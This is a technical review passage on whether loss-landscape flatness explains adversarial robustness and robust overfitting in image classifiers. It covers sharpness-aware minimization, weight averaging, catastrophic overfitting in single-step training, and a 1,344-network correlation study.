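Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, SAM and adversarial training. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD and averaged three runs. The attacks were small. The larger of the two ℓ∞ radii was 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results:

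| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Robust, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Robust, ℓ2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |

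With ρ = 0.4, SAM raised robust accuracy at 1/255 by 16.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. This was about a third of the improvement from adversarial training at the same radius, and at 2/255 the fraction was only a tenth. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so the SAM network's robust accuracy at 8/255 would be at most about 16%, and probably close to zero.

Wei and colleagues propose SAM as a substitute for adversarial training that takes less compute, for use when clean accuracy must not drop. Their CIFAR-10 results weaken the case for it. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 radius of 16/255 had almost the same clean accuracy as SAM with ρ = 0.4, and its robust accuracy at 1/255 was 26 points higher. The case is stronger on CIFAR-100, where SAM raised clean accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7% and the same form of adversarial training lowered it to 74.8%. Robust accuracy at 1/255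 was still only 28.3% with SAM, compared with 52.8% with adversarial training.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) extended their experiments to other networks, attacks and tasks in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. They report that SAM reached 25.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, compared with 3.4% for ordinary training with Adam and 11.4% for ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gain is therefore 22 points over Adam but only 14 over SGD. Adversarial training at the usual radii reached 52.4% for ℓ∞ and 57.5% for ℓ2, but its clean accuracy was only 58.3% and 64.2%, against 78.7% for SAM. Adversarial training with a much smaller ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 gave higher clean accuracy (72.1%) and robust accuracy (58.6%) than adversarial training at either of the usual radii.

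SAM improves both clean and robust accuracy compared with ordinary training, but once ρ is large, it too trades clean accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy peaked at 95.5% with ρ = 0.2 and fell to 94.5% with ρ = 0.5, the same as for SGD. Over that range, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.1% to 58.4%.

The gains also varied with the architecture. SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.6% to 42.0% on a wide residual network, and from 21.3% to 24.2% on a vision transformer. The ResNet-18 figures in the same comparison match those for ρ = 0.1, the weakest perturbation tested, which may explain why these gains are small.

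SAM compared most favorably with adversarial training in a text task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews and attacked it by substituting words. SAM lowered one attack's success rate from 22.7% to 17.1% and another's from 84.1% to 74.5%. Three versions of adversarial training did slightly worse on average, but they only added adversarial examples to the training set, which is weaker than attacking the current model at every step.

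It is less clear that flatness explains SAM's robustness. A larger ρ did give more robust networks, as expected if flatness improves robustness. But replacing Adam with SGD, neither of which explicitly flattens the loss, raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 13.9% to 31.7%. SAM with ρ = 0.4 added only slightly more, a further 20 points. Moreover, SAM flattens the clean loss, and Stutz and colleagues found that the flatness of the clean loss was only weakly correlated with robust loss.

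### From weight changes to image changes

The two SAM papers offer the same intuitive argument for why perturbing weights should protect against changes to the image. Consider one layer inside the network that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. An attack δ on the input and a perturbation V of the weights give

$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad (W+V)\,x = Wx + Vx$$

Both shift the layer's output. If SAM trains the later layers to tolerate the shift Vx, they should also tolerate a similar shift Wδ.

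The argument leaves out the size of W. The shift Vx has length at most ρ‖x‖ whatever the weights are, while Wδ grows in proportion to them. For a linear score w·x, the worst weight change of length ρ lowers the correct class's score by ρ‖x‖, and the worst ℓ2 attack lowers it by ε‖w‖. Doubling the weights doubles both the score and the drop caused by the attack, but leaves the drop caused by the weight change the same. Larger weights can therefore offset SAM's perturbation but not an attack. Weight decay limits this growth in practice, but SAM itself does not.

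A relative weight perturbation, as in AWP, fits the argument better. A weight change of length γ‖w‖ can lower the score by up to γ‖w‖‖x‖, as much as an ℓ2 attack of radius γ‖x‖ can. The match is exact only for a linear model in which each image has its own weight perturbation, whereas SAM and AWP both use one perturbation for a whole batch.

The papers support the intuition with a theorem about a simple classification problem. The label y is 1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and a small attack cannot change its sign. Another n features are each only weakly informative, with a Gaussian distribution of mean ηy and variance 1. An attack of radius ε lowers their useful mean from η to η − ε. The classifier adds up all the features, giving weight w₁ to the robust feature and weight 1 to each of the others. The most accurate choices of w₁ are

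$$w_1^{*} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\eta}\;\;\text{(ordinary)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1^{AT} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)}\;\;\text{(adversarial)}$$

so adversarial training relies more on the robust feature. Wei and colleagues prove that SAM also gives w₁ a value above w₁*. For a small ρ, they estimate it as w₁*(1 + ⅔ρ²).

The direction is right, but the estimate is too large by a factor of 2n. The proof replaces the Gaussian factor exp(−w²/2n) with exp(−w²), which removes the number of features. SAM chooses the w₁ at which accuracy is the same at w₁ − ρ and w₁ + ρ. If u is accuracy as a function of w₁, expanding it around w₁* gives a shift of −ρ²u‴/(6u″). Here u‴/u″ = −2w₁*/n, so the correct result is

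$$w_1^{SAM} \approx w_1^{*}\Big(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3n}\Big)$$

With n = 100, η = 0.2 and p = 0.9, ordinary training gives w₁ = 5.49, and adversarial training with ε = 0.1 doubles it to 10.99. For SAM with ρ = 1, the published formula gives 9.16, but the corrected one gives 5.51. In the theorem, SAM also perturbs only w₁, while the real method perturbs every weight. SAM barely changes how much the classifier relies on the robust feature in this model, so the theorem cannot explain gains as large as those in the experiments.

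### Averaging the weights of one run

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps a running mean of the weights from several points in a training run. If w̄ is the mean of n earlier networks, adding the current weights w gives

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar{w}+w}{n+1}$$

Many researchers instead use an exponential moving average (EMA), in which recent weights count for more:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w}+(1-\tau)\,w$$

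with τ slightly below 1. In both versions, training continues from w as usual, and the average serves only for making predictions. Networks with batch normalization usually need new normalization statistics for the averaged weights.

The usual explanation is that training moves around the edges of a low-loss region, so the average of the weights lies near its centre. For example, with a single weight w and the loss ½hw², the updates might alternate between w = 0.1 and w = −0.1. Their average, w = 0, is the minimum. But the curvature is h at all three points, so averaging lowers the loss without reaching a flatter point. Averaging can lead to a flatter point only if the curvature varies across the region.

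Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of other networks, called teachers. They used one ordinary teacher and one adversarially trained teacher. Across five data sets and several forms of adversarial training, they report that the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points. These figures are for the two techniques together, so they don't isolate the effect of SWA. Distillation itself softens the training labels, which makes a network less confident.

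Later tests suggest that averaging is not always needed and does not always prevent robust overfitting. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) repeated the combined method and found almost no difference between the best and last robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a large one on SVHN. Distillation from the robust teacher alone could limit robust overfitting if its settings were well chosen. The benefit of SWA may also depend heavily on when averaging starts and how quickly old weights lose influence. Chen and colleagues started averaging at the first learning-rate cut, which is about when overfitting begins.

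A cleaner test of SWA comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022), which compares several training methods with and without it on a wide residual network. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy without and with SWA:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.88 → 87.02% | 54.15 → 57.50% | 51.35 → 53.98% |
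| TRADES | 85.48 → 85.86% | 56.06 → 56.79% | 53.16 → 54.31% |
| MART | 84.69 → 78.41% | 55.67 → 56.04% | 50.95 → 48.94% |

Plain adversarial training gained 2.6 points under AutoAttack without losing clean accuracy, and two other methods gained 1.3 and 2.3 points. MART, however, lost six points of clean accuracy and two points under AutoAttack, and the AutoAttack loss did not show up in the PGD results.

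Weight averaging can also help when the averaged network only supplies training labels. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) used an EMA network to produce softer labels for the network being trained. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last. They note that weight averaging is thought to smooth the loss landscape, but they designed their method to correct overconfident labels. Reduced overconfidence is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the gain as flatness.

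### Parameter interpolation

In SWA the average has no influence on training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, feed it back. After each epoch, they mix the new weights θᵢ₊₁ with the previous ones θᵢ,

$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\,\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{i+1}$$

and start the next epoch from the mixture. The value of λ rises during training, so early epochs move the network freely and late epochs move it less and less. With λ = 0.9, for instance, the network keeps only a tenth of the distance it travelled in the epoch.

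The method addresses two problems: large swings in robust accuracy early in training and robust overfitting later. To study the first, a network with one hidden layer was trained to separate two noisy rings of points with radii of 0.35 and 1, using attacks of radius 0.1. Robustness dropped repeatedly over 50 epochs of plain adversarial training. In one drop, at epoch 27, the boundary between the classes shifted abruptly, so points near it on one side became misclassified. With interpolation, the boundary moved less, even in an epoch when robustness fell.

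For robust overfitting, they offer a theorem showing that, to first order, the mixture's outputs differ from the previous network's by 1 − λ times the change that the full epoch produced. When λ is close to 1, the network therefore stays close to its earlier, less overfitted state. The same is true of any method that nearly stops the weights from moving. Interpolation with a rising λ works much like gradual early stopping, and the theorem does not involve curvature.

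Interpolation differs from lowering the learning rate because steps within each epoch stay large and only the net movement between epochs shrinks. Liu, Yang and colleagues reject lowering the learning rate because they say it would slow convergence and cause overfitting. Keeping the steps large could be an advantage, since Rice and colleagues found that the onset of robust overfitting appears closely linked to the first cut in the learning rate, but the theorem does not cover this.

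### Reading the landscape plots

Papers on smoothing often include a picture of a rugged loss surface becoming smooth. In Chen and colleagues' code repository, this picture appears under the heading "Flattening the rugged input space", so it concerns changes to the image. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, an article for general readers, discusses the flattened loss under the heading of weight smoothing, which could lead readers to take it as evidence about the weight landscape. Averaging weights may well smooth the input landscape, but a plot of the loss over images cannot show whether the averaged weights lie in a flat region.

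Distillation complicates these plots further, because soft labels lower a network's confidence, which by itself makes the loss less steep in both landscapes.

*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) reports that SWA reduced the length of the loss gradient on test images but not on training images, and presents this as proof of flatter minima. This evidence is even more indirect, because the gradient measures slope rather than curvature. In the one-weight example, averaging reduces the slope from 0.1h to zero while the curvature stays at h. A smaller test gradient does suggest that the averaged weights are closer to a minimum of the test loss, which may explain the better accuracy even if that minimum is no flatter.

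Even a correct plot of the weight landscape shows only one loss, along one or two directions, around one network. Work on catastrophic overfitting shows how much the choice of loss and direction can matter.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes much less compute with single-step attacks, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes robust only to the attack used in training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a typical case in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 26.0% to zero, while its accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack rose from 34.3% to 76.6% and its clean accuracy rose from 54.7% to 80.8%.

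In robust overfitting, by contrast, robustness declines by several points over many epochs but never vanishes. Rice and colleagues also observed robust overfitting in single-step training, so both kinds of overfitting can occur there.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined the collapse at a much finer time scale than earlier work. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8/255 and saved the current weights and their EMA (τ = 0.9995) every 100 batches. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. Measured once per epoch, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% without warning. In the finer record, most of the fall took place within about 75 batches.

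Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The single-step attack also stopped pointing in a harmful direction. The cosine similarity between its direction and that of a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero, meaning the two were no longer related. This similarity had begun to fall 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Accuracy measured with a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, making that attack as misleading as the single-step one.

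### A path that is flat for one loss and steep for another

To see how the weight landscape looked during the collapse, Pan drew a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

and measured both the training objective and PGD robustness along it, recomputing the attack at every point. There were twelve such lines, six from before the collapse and six from after it. On all twelve, the training objective stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the six lines from after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77%, from about 45% to between 10 and 14%. Most of the fall came after α = 0.6.

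Flatness thus depends on the loss being measured. A plot of the single-step loss along this path would be nearly level and would not show that the network at one end was robust and the one at the other end was not. The training objective also did little to push the optimizer back. Flattening that objective further would offer no protection, because the path is already flat.

The comparison is slightly uneven because it sets a relative change in loss beside a relative change in accuracy, and accuracy can change sharply when many images lie close to the decision boundary. Pan's other measurements suggest that some images did lie close to it. The images with the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first, and the order was similar in a second run (a Spearman correlation of 0.48). Even so, the contrast is too large for the difference in metrics to explain.

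The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44 to 46% throughout the event, but this is weak evidence that they lay in a flat region. With τ = 0.9995, weights from the latest 100 batches make up only 5% of the average, and those from the latest 600 only 26%. Shortly after any sudden collapse, the average would therefore still consist mostly of weights from before it. In 11 published CIFAR-10 runs with catastrophic overfitting, the average also collapsed in four, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. In the other seven, it did not collapse before training ended.

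Pan explains the collapse as random drift along directions that hardly affect the training objective. Averaging would cancel out this drift only if it had no preferred direction, and Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training is biased. It eventually shifts the average too. The detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, so the explanation for the average's stability does not fully apply to them.

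Zhao and colleagues argue instead that the collapse occurs because single-step perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to the correct class, which the network learns to use as a label, much as a network with a planted backdoor responds to a hidden trigger. When they added a term that pushed the perturbations away from each class's average pattern, one single-step method no longer collapsed, and its PGD accuracy at the end of training was 34.0% instead of zero. Learning such a pattern should lower the training loss, but Pan found that the loss barely changed. The two findings may be compatible, because Pan measured the loss over hundreds of batches around the collapse, and a network could take longer to exploit the pattern fully.

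Pan used weight averaging in a practical remedy for collapse during single-step adversarial training. The method keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together, and resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, a quarter of a point above training with a multi-step attack, with about half the computation. Continuously pulling the weights towards the average with moderate strength ruined training.

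These results concern a mismatch between two attacks, whereas in robust overfitting the training attack is already strong and the mismatch is between training images and new ones. The robust loss along a path could in principle be flat on training images and steep on new ones, but Pan's experiment does not test this.

### Sharper but more robust networks in distributed training

Weights can also be averaged across several computers instead of across time. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compared two ways for a group of computers, or agents, to train a robust network together. In centralized training, all agents update one shared set of weights. In decentralized training, each agent has its own copy of the network, perturbs its own images to fool that copy, and repeatedly averages its weights with its neighbours'. The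 two decentralized methods studied were diffusion, which averages after each gradient step, and consensus, which averages before it.

Their theory concerns how quickly each method leaves a minimum. They start all agents close to a minimum w* of the average robust loss J and define escaping efficiency after n steps as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,J(w_{k,n}) - J(w^{*})$$

where K is the number of agents and w with the subscripts k and n is the copy held by agent k. A larger value means that the agents have climbed higher out of the valley. Disagreement between the copies adds to this movement. For weak attacks and large batches, Cao, Yuan and Sayed prove that both decentralized methods escape faster than the centralized one, and consensus faster than diffusion. Since sharp minima are easier to leave, the decentralized methods should end up in flatter ones.

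The proof assumes that every image has a single worst perturbation at any given weights and that the curvature near the minimum is constant. The first assumption rules out the sudden jumps in gradient that Liu, Salzmann and colleagues identified as a source of sharpness in adversarial training. The theory is therefore more plausible for weak attacks, and the paper does not extend the conclusion to strong ones.

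Cao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet agreed with the theory when attacks were weak. The decentralized networks had flatter weight landscapes than the centralized one, and consensus was slightly flatter than diffusion. Under strong attacks, some decentralized networks were sharper than the centralized one, yet with large batches they still had higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They conclude that flatness is important for robustness but "not the sole determinant".

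They attribute the exceptions to optimization. With large batches and strong attacks, centralized training did not minimize the robust loss as well, so its network was flatter but had learned less. The early-stopped network of Wu, Xia and Wang and the Entropy-SGD network of Stutz and colleagues were similar cases.

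## A test on 1,344 models (Kim and colleagues, 2023)

The correlation of 0.85 between flatness and robust loss came from 74 networks, all variations on one adversarially trained ResNet-18. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks under much more varied conditions and found that flatness predicted the robust generalization gap poorly. By several measures, sharper networks had smaller gaps. Networks with little or no robustness, which the earlier study did not include, explain only part of the contradiction.

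### Eight training choices

All the networks learned CIFAR-10, and the attack radius was 8/255. Kim and colleagues combined the options for eight training choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 and two wide residual networks |
| Training method | Ordinary, plain adversarial, TRADES, MART |
| Attack steps in training | 1 or 10 |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, with or without AWP |
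| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 |
| Data augmentation | None, or random crops and flips |
| Additional images | No or yes |
| Early stopping | No or yes |

A full cross of these options has 1,536 combinations. Ordinary training has no attack steps, so its combinations that differ only in that setting are duplicates, and removing them leaves 1,344. By this count, 192 networks had no adversarial training and 576 trained against a single-step attack, which risks catastrophic overfitting. The robust generalization gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images.

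For each network, Kim and colleagues computed 17 measures of five kinds: weight norms, margins, smoothness, flatness and gradient norms. They used the training images, clean or attacked, because a measure that requires test images cannot predict how a network will do on them. They calculated the gap with ten-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. On 30 published networks, the gaps under the two attacks had a nearly linear relationship, with two exceptions.

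### Kendall's rank correlation

To compare a measure with the gap, Kim and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which depends only on order. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree among n networks, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose four networks have the following values:

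| Network | Sharpness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 20 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 |
| C | 0.6 | 40 |
| D | 0.8 | 30 |

The two rankings order four of the six pairs the same way. They order A and B differently, because B is sharper but has the smaller gap, and they also order C and D differently, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's τ is usually closer to zero than a Pearson or Spearman correlation on the same data, so its values are not directly comparable with the 0.85 of Stutz and colleagues.

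### Why hold one choice fixed?

A correlation across all the networks can hide or even reverse the correlation within each group, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The product of the layers' weight norms is a mild example. Its correlation with the gap was 0.18 over all the networks but averaged 0.37 within a single architecture. On a logarithmic scale, the product ranged from about 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and from about 140 to 200 for one of the wide networks, so a comparison across architectures mostly reflects network size.

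In an earlier large study of ordinary training, Jiang and colleagues varied one training choice at a time, held the others fixed and averaged the resulting correlations. Kim and colleagues instead held one choice fixed, let the other seven vary and averaged the correlations over the options for the fixed choice. They preferred this method because the older statistic had very large standard deviations in their data, which they attribute to the gap's sensitivity to the training conditions.

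Some of that spread arises because some choices have only two options. Each comparison then involves a single pair of networks, so τ must be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. For example, when only the number of attack steps varied, average-case flatness had a mean correlation of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.82. If every value were 1 or −1, that mean would give a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.58²), or about 0.81.

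Averages of either kind can still hide cases where a measure fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures for ordinary training and found that none ranked networks reliably under all conditions, although some did well under most. Its criticism of the averages used by Jiang and colleagues also applies to averages taken with one choice held fixed.

### The flatness results

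Kim and colleagues tested four measures of flatness. The formulas in their supplement determine how to read the signs:

- Noise sensitivity is 1/σ, where σ is the largest random noise in the weights that raises the error rate by less than ten points.
- Worst-case sharpness is the rise in loss after one uphill step of length 0.1 in weight space, as in SAM.
- Adaptive worst-case sharpness scales that step to the size of the weights, as in ASAM.
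- Average-case flatness is the measure of Stutz and colleagues, with the same radius and the same number of random weight changes.

For all four, a higher value means a sharper network. The supplement describes a high noise sensitivity as a sign of flatness, but this contradicts its own formula, since a network that tolerates only a little noise has a small σ and a large 1/σ. A positive correlation with the gap therefore supports the flatness account in every row below:

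| Measure | Training images | All networks | Training robust loss up to 1.5 | Groups with similar robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise sensitivity | Clean | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Noise sensitivity | Attacked | 0.59 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| Worst-case sharpness | Clean | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| Worst-case sharpness | Attacked | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | Clean | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
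| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | Attacked | −0.25 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average-case flatness | Attacked | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.12 |

For the last column, they sorted the networks by training robust loss into groups 0.1 wide and averaged the correlations within the groups.

Across all the networks, the only strong support for the flatness account is the correlation of 0.59 for noise sensitivity on attacked images, and it comes mostly from the difference between robust and non-robust networks. An ordinary network misclassifies nearly every attacked training image, so noise in its weights cannot raise the error by another ten points, and its measured noise sensitivity is close to zero. Its gap is also close to zero, because it fails on training and test images alike. Robust networks have higher values on both measures, so most pairs of a robust and a non-robust network count toward a positive correlation.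 Among networks with similar robust loss, the correlation is −0.19, a clear case of Simpson's paradox.

Across all the networks, average-case flatness has the most negative τ, at −0.36. This means that the sharper network had the smaller gap in about 68% of pairs. The relationship is moderate and in the opposite direction to the one Stutz and colleagues found.

### Early stopping and published networks

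Among networks with a training robust loss of at most 1.5, the correlation between worst-case sharpness on clean images and the gap was close to zero for those stopped early. It was clearly negative for those trained to the end, so flatter networks in that group tended to have larger gaps. Kim and colleagues report a mean correlation of −0.32 across the two groups, with a standard deviation of 0.27, which implies correlations of about −0.05 and −0.59.

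A likely reason is that a badly overfitted network can fit its clean training images almost perfectly, and cross-entropy has little curvature when the fit is that close. The network then appears flat on those images, and its large gap shows up only on new ones. On attacked training images, which are fitted less closely, the same measure had almost no correlation with the gap (0.02 under the same limit on the loss).

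Kim and colleagues then applied their measures to more than 100 networks from RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They single out the average loss, the probability margin and the length of the input gradient as consistent across all three data sets, and none of these is a flatness measure. This check cannot separate the effects of training choices, because the published networks differ in their activation functions and training data, and RobustBench does not record details such as early stopping. But the lack of a consistent flatness result agrees with the earlier work of Stutz and colleagues, who measured eight RobustBench networks and found that the flatter ones tended to have higher robust loss.

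### What explains the conflict with the 2021 study?

Stutz and colleagues mainly compared flatness with robust loss on test images, whereas Kim and colleagues compared it with the gap between training and test accuracy. The two studies also used different images to measure flatness and covered different ranges of networks.

The target alone cannot explain the conflict, because flatness also went with a smaller gap in the 2021 data. Stutz and colleagues divided their methods into three groups, and the gap in robust error grew with sharpness across them, from 18.0 to 29.2 to 51.1 points. For the 19 methods in their main table, the Kendall correlation between the average-case flatness measure and the gap is about 0.67. Kim and colleagues obtained −0.36 with the same statistic, kind of target and definition of flatness.

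The target does matter for interpreting the −0.36. Across the 1,344 networks, the average-case flatness measure, which is higher for sharper networks, had a correlation of −0.42 with robust accuracy on test images. Flatter networks therefore tended to be more robust on new images, as in the 2021 study, but also to have larger gaps. Both can be true because a network with no robustness has almost no gap. If such networks are sharp, they link sharpness to both small gaps and low robust accuracy on test images.

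The range of networks therefore best explains the negative sign. All the networks in the 2021 study had learned at least some robustness. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a training robust loss of at most 1.5, the correlation between average-case flatness and the gap weakened from −0.36 to −0.15. When they also held the number of attack steps fixed, the correlation averaged 0.02. The standard deviation of 0.18 implies a correlation of about 0.20 for one number of steps and −0.16 for the other. Even if the higher value is for the ten-step networks, which most resemble those of Stutz and colleagues, it is far below 0.67.

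Part of the remaining difference may come from measuring flatness on training images instead of test images. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 6 points above the wrong one on an attacked training image, but only 1 point above it on an attacked test image. If a random weight change raises or lowers each gap by 2 points with equal probability, the average loss rises by 0.007 on the training image and by 0.37 on the test image. The same network therefore looks much flatter on training images it has overfitted than on new images.

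Stutz and colleagues found that flatness on training images predicted robust loss on test images, so this difference does not remove the relationship in their networks. But their comparison changed only the images used to measure flatness and kept test loss as the target. Neither study reports flatness on both training and test images for Kim and colleagues' varied networks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

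The 2021 networks also differed mainly in how far they had overfitted, so any property that changes during overfitting would be a good predictor. Kim and colleagues mixed early-stopped and fully trained networks, three architectures and different amounts of data, all of which can change flatness and the gap separately. The 0.85 therefore holds for one family of networks, but there is little reason to expect it elsewhere. *Position* (2025), a paper on fragile generalization measures in ordinary training, recommends testing measures against such changes before treating them as explanations.

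### Training loss and input gradients

The strongest single predictors of the gap were measures of how closely a network fitted its attacked training images. Training robust loss had a correlation of −0.78 with the gap, so a closer fit went with a larger gap. Some of this correlation follows from how the gap is defined, because a lower training loss usually means a higher training accuracy, which directly widens the gap. Kim and colleagues conclude that lowering the loss beyond a certain point harms generalization. Their plot is better evidence for this than the correlation, because the networks that were most robust on test images had training losses between about 0.5 and 1.0 rather than the lowest losses.

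When Kim and colleagues grouped the networks by robust loss, the best predictor of the gap was the length of the input gradient, which is how steeply the loss on a clean image changes with its colour values. Its correlation with the gap was −0.35 within the groups, the strongest of any measure, and −0.42 over all the networks. Networks with larger input gradients on training images tended to have smaller gaps.

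The fit to clean images does not fully explain why the input gradient predicts the gap, because the ordinary loss on clean images had a correlation of only 0.03 with the gap within the groups. Fit was a possible explanation because a large gradient might simply indicate a looser fit. In logistic regression, for example, the input gradient has length p‖w‖, where p is the probability of the wrong class and w the weights, and a closer fit shortens it by lowering p.

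The gradient adds useful but limited information. For networks with a training robust loss of at most 1.5, a linear combination of the gradient and that loss had a correlation of 0.81 with the gap, compared with 0.76 for the loss alone. When Kim and colleagues used the same two quantities to predict robust accuracy on test images, they explained just 9% of the variation. Replacing the gradient with noise sensitivity on attacked images raised the share to 48%, and replacing it with adaptive worst-case sharpness on clean images raised it to 41%. Flatness measures can therefore be more informative about test robustness than about the gap. Across all 1,344 networks, those that were sharper by either of these two measures tended to have higher robust accuracy.

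Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and Combating Robust Overfitting via Input Loss Landscape Analysis and Regularization*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about input gradients. They trace robust overfitting to the input loss landscape, treat a steep loss as part of the problem, and try to reduce overfitting by regularizing the loss gradients. Both findings can be true, because changing the gradients during training can have a different effect from what a comparison among finished networks might suggest. Kim and colleagues did not test how penalizing the input gradient affects the gap. Their correlation shows that a small gradient on training images does not guarantee good generalization, but it does not show that making gradients larger would help.

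Smoothing the loss around an image should make a network more robust on that image. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the image, and used a second-order approximation to show why this should help. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 before the network changes its answer. With a slope of 1 and no curvature, an attacker must move the image a distance of 1. Keeping the slope at 1 but raising the curvature to 4 reduces the distance to 0.5, and so does a slope of 2 with no curvature. The calculation doesn't show whether robustness on training images carries over to new ones.

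### The Weight-Curvature Index

The poor results for flatness may mean that curvature has to be combined with the size of the weights. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) had already derived a penalty on the trace of the Hessian from a PAC-Bayes bound, the kind of guarantee for noisy weights that Wu and colleagues used for AWP. The method penalizes the trace for only the top layer to save computation. It was among the best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and significantly improved robust accuracy on ImageNet.

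Xu and Zhang, in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024), turned a similar bound into a measure. For a network with layers k, the index is

$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\;\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

where ‖W_k‖_F is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights, and Tr(H_k) is the trace of the Hessian of the robust loss for that layer.

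The derivation adds random noise of variance σ_k² to the weights of each layer. Apart from the training loss and constants, the bound then contains

$$\sum_k \left( \frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2} + \sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k) \right)$$

where λ is a positive constant. The left-hand term measures how far the noisy weights are from a prior centred at zero, and it falls as the noise grows. The right-hand term limits the rise in loss caused by the noise, so it grows with the noise. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives √(2/λ) times the index.

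One advantage of the index over the trace alone is that it does not change when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down by the same factor. In the earlier example with two weights and the loss ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)², the trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), but the index is 2 at both points. The index still changes if only one unit within a layer is rescaled.

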